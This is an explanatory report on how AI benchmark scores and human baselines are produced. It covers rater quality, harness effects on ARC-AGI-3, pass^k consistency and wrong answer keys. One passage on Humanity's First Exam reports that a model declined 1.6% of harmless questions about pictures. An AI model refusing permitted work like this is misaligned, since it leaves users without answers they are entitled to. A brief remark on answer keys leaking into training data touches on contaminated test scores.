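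Online raters may also get their answers from AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey respondents on the platforms Mechanical Turk and Prolific, cites estimates that 5% to 35% of respondents use language models. This pulls the human score towards the model's. If people score 70% unaided and a model scores 90%, a group in which one person in five pastes in the model's answers will average 74%. Testing people in a supervised room removes most of the risk, but it costs more and limits researchers to people who live nearby.

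### Instructions, time and tools

A fair comparison gives people and models the same task. *GAIN* (2026) is a benchmark of decisions about whether to follow a rule, break it or refer the matter to someone else. Seven crowd workers judged each of its 1,200 scenarios, using the same instructions as the models. The only difference was that people answered by clicking a button, while models wrote structured text. Dummy scenarios that told workers which option to pick identified anyone who wasn't reading.

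Small changes in the test conditions can matter even when the questions are the same. Kang and colleagues had 100 people answer two-choice questions about images online. People saw an image either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for the eyes to move, or for as long as they liked. They read the question for the first time either before or after the image.

| Time with the image | Question after the image | Question before the image |
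|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of 20 models, 13 beat people tested in the hardest condition, but only 6 beat people tested in the easiest. Researchers who wanted a fair comparison would be unlikely to limit people to a glimpse, so the 14-point range in human scores overstates how much the usual choices matter. But showing the question first added five points even when people had unlimited time, and few papers would mention the order.

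The published scores varied more. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 99%, but Kang and colleagues' participants managed 61% at best, where guessing gives 50%. The participants saw the images at a fixed size on a screen and couldn't zoom in, which probably explains much of the gap. Kang and colleagues add that the published score was meant only to show that people could do the task. Testing careful people in good conditions makes sense for that purpose. But when a model's score appears beside the human score, readers tend to take the human score as a measure of how people usually do, which is misleading.

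### Combining the answers

Researchers can turn the same answers into quite different scores. Suppose five raters each answer 80% of the questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least three of the five are right, which happens with probability

10 × 0.8^3 × 0.2^2 + 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2 + 0.8^5 ≈ 0.94.

The human baseline is then 80% if the researchers average the raters and 94% if they let them vote.

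Real raters gain less from voting because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose each rater has a 95% chance of answering correctly on four-fifths of the questions and only a 20% chance on the rest, which are trick questions. The average is still 80%, but the majority is now right only 81% of the time. Readers therefore can't work out how a single person would do from a paper that reports only a majority vote. Tedeschi and colleagues recommend publishing every rater's answers so that others can recalculate the score.

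Most of SuperGLUE's human scores come from majority votes, but the 80.0 for WiC is an average of individual scores. People were already ahead of the models on that task, and a vote would probably have widened their lead.

SQuAD, the benchmark that asks for a phrase from a paragraph, used a harsher method. Its creators collected at least three answers to each question, treated one as the human's answer and marked it against the others. The human score of 82.3% therefore measures how often people chose exactly the same words. If one worker highlights "in 1912" and the others highlight "1912", the first worker's answer is marked wrong. The creators also paid workers $9 an hour and advised them to answer five questions in two minutes. Tedeschi and colleagues reasonably think the method probably underestimated people's ability.

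In a later version, SQuAD 2.0, the human answer was chosen by majority vote, and the suggested time for human raters was a minute per question. The best models led people by 8.3 points on the first version and by 4.1 on the second. The better human test may explain part of the smaller lead, but the second version also added questions with no answer, which could have made it harder for models.

### How many people and questions

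SimpleBench's human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people. Another nine would have had a different average, and the likely size of the difference depends on how much individual scores vary. If their standard deviation was 10 points, which is an assumption, the 95% interval for the average is

83.7 ± 2.31 × 10 / √9 = 83.7 ± 7.7,

or about 76% to 91%. (The 2.31 is the usual multiplier for a sample of nine.) The 81.9% once reported for a Claude Fable model is well inside this range, so the data could not show whether the average person was better than the model. To distinguish scores 1.8 points apart, SimpleBench would have needed about 120 people.

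A standard deviation of ten points may be too low for trick questions. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people 20 Japanese children's riddles each. The average score was 52.9%, with a 95% interval from 46.6% to 59.2%, which implies a standard deviation of about 36 points. Scores clustered at 0 and 20 out of 20, so the average describes few of the participants. GPT-5's score fell inside the interval, but Mizumoto and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the model and people equal. A model that solves half the riddles does far better than many of these people and far worse than many others.

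According to Tedeschi and colleagues, SuperGLUE's most glaring fault is that, on almost every task, people answered only a sample of the questions while models answered all of them. On BoolQ, people answered 3%. A random sample favours neither side, but it makes the human score less precise. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a 95% interval from about 83% to 95%, so the best model's 92.4% was not clearly better.

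Tedeschi and colleagues found no real evidence that the language models of 2023 were superhuman. They added that the same faults left no basis for claiming that people were still better.

### Expert scores on GPQA and FrontierMath

Newer benchmarks often test experts, so the human score depends on who counts as one. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives results for two groups of people on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Experts who had a doctorate in the subject or were working towards one scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that they identified in retrospect. A model's score would need the same adjustment before being compared with the 74%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, or 12% after correcting for guessing, despite spending more than half an hour on average with free access to the web.

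Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Selecting questions this way inflates those experts' scores, because it keeps questions they guessed correctly and drops those on which they made careless mistakes. It lowers the non-experts' scores for the same reason. The 69.7% scored by the experts OpenAI recruited is a better measure of expert performance, because their answers were not used to select the questions.

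Epoch AI's mathematics contest at MIT gave people better conditions than most raters get. Teams of four or five could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and other participants received $150. But teams had only four and a half hours for 23 problems, which is less than 12 minutes each if they took them one at a time. In a survey afterwards, participants reported spending about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

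The contest produced four possible human baselines:

| How the score is calculated | Human teams | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% |
| Solved by at least one team | 35% | 22% |
| Average team, adjusted for difficulty | 30% | 37% |
| Solved by at least one team, adjusted for difficulty | 52% | 37% |

The average team's score probably understates what mathematicians can do, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced subjects. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it makes up for that, but it gives people eight attempts and the model only one. The adjustment accounts for the contest's higher share of research-level problems, which was 70%, compared with 40% in the full benchmark.

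Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% the most informative range for human performance on the full benchmark, but says the adjustment behind it may not work. The adjustment predicts 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full set. If it inflates human scores in the same proportion, the human range falls to roughly 15% to 27%. On the contest problems, o4-mini beat the average team by less than one problem.

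### What "100% solvable" means

ARC Prize Foundation tested far more people than Epoch AI did. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco to play the benchmark's games, which have no stated rules. Each person had 90 minutes and received about $130, plus $5 per game won. They got the same information as the models, had one attempt at each game, and didn't know that the test involved AI. The foundation had earlier ruled out using play data from its website, because some visitors might have practised anonymously before logging in.

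The Foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people won each game, usually out of ten or more. The designers revised or dropped games that proved too hard. On the 25 public games, individual players won only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players won the easiest game, but only two of fourteen won the hardest.

The same applies to the 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates from ARC Prize's charts that about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task in the set used to rank models solved it, so the average person solved about half. GPT-5.2 reached that level, with 52.9%, long before GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. The best models now score far above the average person.

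The rule that two people must solve each task also lets some very hard puzzles through. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is still about a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will. The average may also be low because some puzzles have several reasonable answers but the key accepts only one. This is probably uncommon, since models have recently reached 95.8%, which would be hard if they often had to guess between equally good answers.

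ARC-AGI-3 also scores players by how few actions they need on each level. ARC Prize first used the second-best human player as the standard, then changed it to the median. The median covers only people who finished the level, because the others have no action count for it. A forum user called momom2 complained that this kind of scoring guarantees people a high score and prevents models from showing superhuman performance. The first complaint is fair if readers take 100% to be a typical person's score. But ARC Prize also publishes the number of attempts and wins for each public game, so anyone can calculate a stricter human score. The second is less of a problem now that ARC Prize has raised the maximum for each level from 100% to 115%, though this still leaves little room above the human standard.

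### Placing a model among human players

Leelawat and Griffin estimated what share of human players each model would beat, which an average alone doesn't show. Their five students scored between 0.89 and 1.80, with an average of 1.43 and a standard deviation of about 0.31. GPT-5 scored 2.10, a little more than two standard deviations above the average. If human scores follow a bell curve, GPT-5 would beat about 98% of players like these students.

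To see how much the results depended on chance, Leelawat and Griffin repeatedly resampled the students, questions and model runs at random and recalculated the percentiles. The 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from the 86th to the 100th percentile. For GPT-4.1, which scored 1.45, almost the same as the human average, it ran from the 0th to the 91st. Five students were enough to show that GPT-5 was better than most such players, but gave almost no information about where GPT-4.1 ranked.

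The exact figure of 98 is less reliable than the general result. No student scored close to GPT-5, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the best student's score. The estimate also compares GPT-5 with computer science students at a leading university who had answered an advertisement about solving detective cases, so GPT-5's percentile in the general population could well be higher.

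### The human score for Humanity's Last Exam

Nobody appears to have measured human experts' overall score on Humanity's Last Exam, although articles about the exam often put it at about 90%. Steel.dev's benchmark entry for the exam lists the human score as "N/A", and the company IntuitionLabs notes that the study published in *Nature* has no directly measured overall human score.

Experts did take part, but as reviewers of the questions. Scale AI, one of the exam's two organizers, explains that reviewers with graduate degrees scored the proposed questions against a set of criteria and gave feedback to their writers. Such review improves an exam but doesn't produce a human score. It may still have encouraged the belief that experts had taken the exam and done well. For instance, Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* reported that "humans excel" at the exam.

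It isn't obvious what a human score would mean here. The questions range from ancient Palmyrene inscriptions to the anatomy of birds, so any one expert would probably fail most of them. The people who wrote the questions would together score close to 100%, because they know the answers. Experts who answer only questions in their own field might score 90%, but someone would have to test that. Claude Fable 5's reported score of 80.3% is almost certainly higher than any single person could manage, but we don't know how it compares with the score of a group of specialists.

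### When a rough baseline is enough

Good human data are expensive. The basic payments to ARC Prize's 458 participants come to about $60,000, before bonuses, rooms and staff. Precision in the human score is arguably wasted once models are far ahead, because an error of a few points no longer changes the result. In Leelawat and Griffin's study, five students were enough to place GPT-5 above most players. On FrontierMath, the choice between human scores of 19% and 52% decided whether o4-mini was ahead of people, but it hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest problems.

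The argument works well for random error but less well for a badly run test. On BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic task, a model led the average rater by 38 points mainly because the raters did so badly. More raters of the same kind would have made the figure more precise but no less misleading. The two human scores for V* also differ by 38 points, so a model could be far ahead of one group and far behind the other. A rough baseline is good enough if the model's lead exceeds any error the test conditions could plausibly have caused. Readers can judge that only if the researchers describe those conditions.

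Models also can't lead by much on benchmarks where people do well. A perfect model would beat SimpleBench's human average by 16 points and SuperGLUE's by 10. On COPA, a SuperGLUE task about causes and effects, the human score is 100%, so no model can be ahead. On benchmarks like these, a few points decide whether a model is ahead, so a rough human score isn't precise enough to tell.

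## How the model's score is produced, and why one model can have several

A benchmark score depends on the testing setup as well as the model, though people usually attribute it to the model alone. A harness, meaning the software around the model, has to send it each question, supply any tools, store earlier work and record the answers. Testers also decide how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets and how much money to spend. These choices can change the same model's score by tens of points.

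For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games with no stated rules, varied with the harness. In September 2026 it scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, against a human standard of 100%. It scored 99.9% with a harness that kept its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize ran both tests on the same 55 unpublished games.

### What an ARC-AGI-3 score measures

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to find out what these actions do and how to win. The scoring rule, which ARC Prize Foundation describes in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), rewards players who need few actions. Leaving aside a cap for very fast play, a completed level earns

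(*h* / *a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the model used and *h* is the number used by the median person among those who finished the level. If the median person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 earns 25% and a model that needs 100 earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the last level carries a third of the weight, so a model that fails only that level gets at most 67%.

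A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra won 62.7% of the games. It could have finished every level with about 26% more actions than the median person, since 1 / 1.26² is about 0.63, or it could have played some games very efficiently and got stuck in others.

Only actions in the game count toward the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. People could also stop to think, but ARC Prize asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and cut them off after 30. Models had a limit on actions instead, and a run ended when the model had used five times as many actions on a level as the median person.

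The human figures come from ARC Prize's test-centre sessions in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 players and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, 135 of which were included in the benchmark. ARC Prize discarded sessions in which players skipped quickly from game to game.

### Two ways to remember a game

A game takes many turns, and at each turn the harness sends the model a new request. The model can use what happened earlier only if the harness includes it in the request. The standard harness passes on the notes that the model has written for itself, but not its hidden reasoning. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves that reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

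ARC Prize tested several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
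| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Raising the reasoning effort improved scores a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none" (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). The well-known 99.9% score was the best of several runs, but the choice of run made little difference. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so a single game could account for the whole spread in the table's Provider Adapter scores.

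More reasoning usually costs more, but here it made the runs cheaper because the model finished games in fewer actions and so needed fewer requests. Keeping the earlier reasoning also saved money. According to Constantin, in the 167 cases where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster. The 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players between $15 and $20 for each game they tried.

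ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure must be for the Provider Adapter, because a model that did this well on so many levels would score above 90%. It is strong evidence that the model learns unfamiliar games efficiently, but weaker evidence about how it does so. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that efficient play does not settle questions about the underlying ability to adapt.

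### Which score is the fair one

ARC Prize prefers a plain harness because an elaborate one can contain much of the solution. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how researchers built harnesses while looking at three of the public games and then tested them on the rest. One harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize also released a harness that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human solutions. A high score with harnesses like these is weak evidence of what the model could do in a new situation.

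OpenAI objects that a harness can also be too plain. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games. The model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI found that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its scores. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official ranking had got past the first.

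OpenAI has the better argument when models are compared with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago and retained reasoning doesn't give hints about any particular game. ARC Prize's warning applies much more strongly to harnesses written for its games. When companies' models are compared with each other, the standard harness has the advantage of running them all on the same software, but this may still handicap models trained to rely on earlier reasoning.

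Comparing scores from different harnesses is unfair. Constantin found that many reports, including some by the same outlet, had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. But the title of Constantin's article goes too far in the other direction. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra still scored about 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's score would give only about 23%, so the Provider Adapter can't explain the 99.9% without a much better model.

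Later results haven't settled the question. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% by December 2026, but only with the Provider Adapter. The winner of that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. Frieder describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. It used a freely available model that saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files it could read later. The entry scored higher than GPT-6 Astra did with the standard harness, but it played different games and was built for this benchmark, so this doesn't show that the free model is better.

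### Specialised harnesses and second attempts

Some harnesses do far more than store notes. Zeng, Wang and colleagues present one, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write a program that describes how the game works, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and correct the program when they are wrong. The model then plans its moves inside the program, where mistakes don't use up actions in the game. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% without Schema and 95.4% with it. With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99.0%.

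Part of that rise comes from extra attempts. Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which the model had scored below 80, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. People had only one attempt at each game. If a system scores 100% on half its attempts and zero on the rest, its average is 50%. One rerun after each failure raises that average to 75%, although the system hasn't improved. A rerun rule can't explain most of a rise from 13% to 95%, but it can easily explain the last few points, and those points decide whether a system appears to match people.

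The public games are also easier than the unpublished ones, and anyone can study them while writing a harness. This makes the Schema scores hard to compare with GPT-6 Astra's. NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar increase for its agent system AVO, which raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. NVIDIA correctly presents this as a result for the complete system.

### Spending

A model's score is more informative when reported with its cost. The charts in ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plot score against cost, with a line connecting each model's results at several reasoning levels. Scores typically rise quickly at first and then flatten out as cost increases. Someone who compares two models using one point from each line may be comparing a cheap run of one with an expensive run of the other.

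A model's cost can also change. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, on an index that combines several benchmarks. Gemini 4 Argon cost $1.99 per task and GPT-6 Astra $3.26, but Google was charging half price as an introductory offer. At the full price of $3.98, Gemini 4 Argon would be the more expensive model. It also produced 62,000 tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so it was more efficient only when measured in dollars at the introductory price.

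### Who runs the test

Developers can choose which of their results to advertise. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%, while ARC Prize published both scores and the table of reasoning levels on the same day. Constantin adds that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch. ARC Prize measured the 99.9% itself, so none of this makes that score wrong. An outside tester is useful mainly because it also publishes the less flattering runs.

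Outside testing is difficult because the developer wants to keep the model private and the tester wants to keep the questions private. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send its games to the developer's servers, where they could leak into later training data, so it keeps a separate set of 55 games for competition entries, which run offline. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind that ran proprietary benchmarks inside cryptographically secured computing environments. If this approach works at scale, people would need to take less on trust from either side.

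### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that "THE key question" was how robustly the system can build models of unfamiliar games. An average score doesn't measure this robustness, because a model that scores 90% may fail the same tenth of the questions every time, or it may fail any question one time in ten.

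Researchers use two measures to separate these cases. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k* is the share that it solves in all *k*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

With a single attempt the two are equal, and they move apart as *k* grows.

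| Success rate per attempt | At least 1 of 4 | All 4 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% | 41.0% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 97% | Almost 100% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 96.1% | 85.1% |

Pass@*k* is the natural measure when answers are easy to check. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can let a model try a hundred times and keep the one proof that works. Pass^*k* matters when someone will use every answer unchecked, and how high it needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

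Real errors are rarely independent. If a model always answers the same 97% of questions correctly and misses the other 3%, its pass^4 is 97%, not the 88.5% that independent errors would give. Testers therefore have to measure consistency by asking each question several times.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026 to measure this kind of consistency on easy questions. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original prompt and three variants that make small changes, such as different names or a different layout. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

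Each of the 18 models answered every prompt six times, without tools. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the estimate of pass^4 for that prompt is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct:

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This gives 100% for six correct answers, 33% for five, 7% for four and 0% for fewer. The exam's main score, family pass^4, multiplies the four prompts' values together and then averages over all the families. It estimates how often a model would get 16 answers in a row right, four for each prompt in a family. One wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts the family's score to a third.

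| Model | Single try | All 4 tries at one prompt | All 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

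The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single try but average 85.8% on the family score. If their errors were independent, that average would be about 60%, so their mistakes cluster on particular prompts.

*Humanity's First Exam* concludes that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and mostly fail to use it reliably, because they solve nearly 100% of families at least once in 16 tries. This is weak evidence, since one correct answer to any of a family's four prompts is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra, however, seems to fail about eleven of the 544 prompts nearly every time and to answer almost all the others correctly every time, so asking it again wouldn't help much. If its errors were random, its single-try rate would lead it to answer 91.5% of prompts correctly on all four tries, but it did so on 97.5%. Weaker models are more erratic, and on average across the 18 models, about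 half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model failed on all six tries.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Many were nearly right, with a count off by one or a single wrong element. The percentage is approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, sorted the errors by cause. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

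More reasoning did little to reduce these visual mistakes. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Reasoning effort also affects consistency more than the usual average score suggests. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra lost 3 points on a single try but 18 points on the family score.

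The score also depends on how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, and the exam counts refusals as failures. If it counted them as correct, the model's family score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4%. Counting refusals as failures seems reasonable for questions about coffee mugs, but it measures something other than perception or reasoning.

The exam also makes models look less reliable than they would be on ordinary easy questions. Its creators kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and they chose the variants in a similar way. Most of the 18 models came out after this selection, so their failures didn't affect which prompts were kept, but they may share weaknesses with the older models used in the selection.

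### People are inconsistent too

The four people who tried each original prompt could use only pen and paper or a plain notepad. Twelve of the 18 models scored above the 90.8% that people averaged on the prompts kept for the exam with a single try, even though the selection of prompts favours people.

The exam didn't measure how consistent people are, because no one answered a prompt twice or saw the variants. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each attempt, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since someone who understands a question will tend to get it right again. All four people were correct on 63% of the prompts, but that measures agreement between different people. So the exam is good evidence that leading models still make surprising mistakes on easy questions, but it can't show that a person would be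 more reliable.

People and models find different tasks hard. Across all candidate prompts, people did best on vision, at 84%, and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76%. The 18 models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, though these figures cover only the prompts in the final exam. A person checking a model's work would therefore catch many of its errors on pictures but might introduce errors into its arithmetic.

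Many of the human errors were slips. Three of four people named a real treaty when a question asked about an event that had never happened. Three of four left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. A reviewer checked all 248 wrong human answers and attributed 244 to the person and four to the question or its answer key.

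## Wrong answer keys and the limits they set on measurement

The short puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam* are easy to check, and the review of people's wrong answers found few faults in the answer key. On harder benchmarks, experts who rechecked the keys have found faults in a much larger share of the questions, sometimes more than a quarter.

Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. A perfect solver answers those 50 questions correctly, loses the mark for each and scores about 950. More generally, a model's score is

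*s* = *a*(1 − *e*) + *me*,

where *a* is its accuracy on the sound questions, *e* is the share of questions with wrong keys, and *m* is how often the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. The table assumes that *e* is 5% and *m* is zero.

| Accuracy on sound questions | Score | Share of lost marks due to the key |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5% | 7% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 72% |
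| 99.5% | 94.5% | 91% |

Errors in the answer key hardly affect a weak model's score, because the model loses most of its marks through its own mistakes. But near the top of the scale, most of the answers marked wrong are correct answers that don't match a faulty key.

Wrong keys also make strong systems hard to rank. If one system solves 99% of the sound questions and another solves 99.5%, the real difference is about five questions in 1,000. If the 50 faulty questions are ambiguous and each system has an even chance of choosing the reading in the key, luck will typically separate their scores on those questions by about five as well. A small lead is therefore very weak evidence that one system is better.

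If the answer key to a 1,000-question benchmark has 50 wrong answers, a score well above 950 is suspicious. To reach 990, even a perfect solver would have to match 40 of the wrong answers. That could happen if the questions are ambiguous or lead everyone to the same mistake the question writer made. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that the model's training data contained the answer key.

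Wrong answer keys limit the score that either a person or a model can earn by answering correctly, but people may make the same mistakes as the question writer more often than models do. If so, a wrong key raises the human score and lowers the model's.

### Finding faulty questions from models' answers

Rechecking thousands of questions by hand is expensive. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the pattern of models' right and wrong answers to decide which questions experts should check. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, and mark each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the table covers 90 models and 997 questions.

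Most benchmarks report a single average score for each model. Truong and colleagues take this practice at its word and assume that the average captures everything the answers reveal about a model's ability. They show that this implies a single underlying ability, and that the answers then follow the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

P(model *i* answers question *j* correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ))).

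Here *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability and *z*ⱼ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance.

Under this formula, a more able model is more likely to succeed on every question. Models that solve one question should therefore tend to solve the others too. Suppose that, of 90 models, 30 solve both of two questions, 40 solve only the first, 15 only the second and 5 neither. The correlation between the questions has the same sign as

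30 × 5 − 40 × 15 = −450.

Only 43% of the models that solved the first question also solved the second, compared with 75% of those that failed the first. Under the Rasch model, a negative correlation like this could arise only by chance. One possible reason for it is that the answer key for one of the questions is wrong, so the better models are marked wrong for answering it correctly.

Truong and colleagues calculate three statistics of this kind for each question. The tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely right-or-wrong results on two questions would be related if each reflected a continuous skill, and they average it over all the other questions. The scalability coefficient measures how strongly a question is related to the rest of the test, compared with what chance would produce. The item-total correlation relates success on the question to models' total scores. All three should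 be positive, so a low or negative value suggests that the question may be flawed.

A negative correlation doesn't prove that a question is faulty. Sound questions can have negative correlations if a benchmark tests several skills and models that are good at one tend to be poor at another. Models from the same company also tend to make similar mistakes, which can hide faults. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

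They then ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by average tetrachoric correlation and gave the 50 most suspect from each to human reviewers. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for a set of Thai exams. On one benchmark, the reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 questions, or 84%. The paper gives this as the highest rate among the nine benchmarks, but Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* presents it as the result across all of them.

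Some of the faults are simple mistakes. A GSM8K question asks how much four girls raised for a carnival. The correct sum is 750 + 430 + 700 + 300 = 2,180, but the key uses 400 for the last girl and gives 2,280. In the Thai set, text-recognition software misread the numeral for seven as three, which removed the correct option. An econometrics question in MMLU refers to "question 21", which the benchmark doesn't include.

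Other faults are in the grading software. One GSM8K question asks what someone paid for popsicles and ice cream. The answer is $7, but the software gave no credit to models that wrote "$7.00".

### Two very different 42% figures

The AI Index 2026 gives GSM8K an error rate of 42%, based on the 50 questions that Truong and colleagues picked as most likely to be faulty. Reviewers found 21 of them invalid, a share that the chart behind the figure reports as Precision@50. The 42% is easy to misread as the share of all GSM8K questions that are faulty. If 42% of all the answer keys were wrong, a perfect solver would score about 58%, yet leading models score close to 100%.

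Truong and colleagues say about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid. That is probably too low. The labels they used to test their method, which came from an earlier revision, mark 88 of the 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid, and their own reviewer found 16 more. They also report that about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, but roughly 28 of those were grading faults. That figure depends on the software that scored the answers, so it shouldn't be applied to GSM8K results from other graders.

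Even a small share of faulty questions can change a ranking. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the revision and the second-highest after it. Strong models' scores on the benchmark are so close that a few questions can move a model many places. The jump reflects the unreliability of the original ranking more than any large change in DeepSeek-R1's measured ability.

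Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revised version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven. If correct solutions to all 19 would have been marked wrong, a solver who got every problem right would have scored 62% on the old version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% in March would then correspond to about 61% of the sound problems, which makes the rise to GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% in September less steep. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the revision raised all scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

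Epoch AI also reviews other organizations' benchmarks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. Another four lacked enough information for a verdict.

### Humanity's Last Exam

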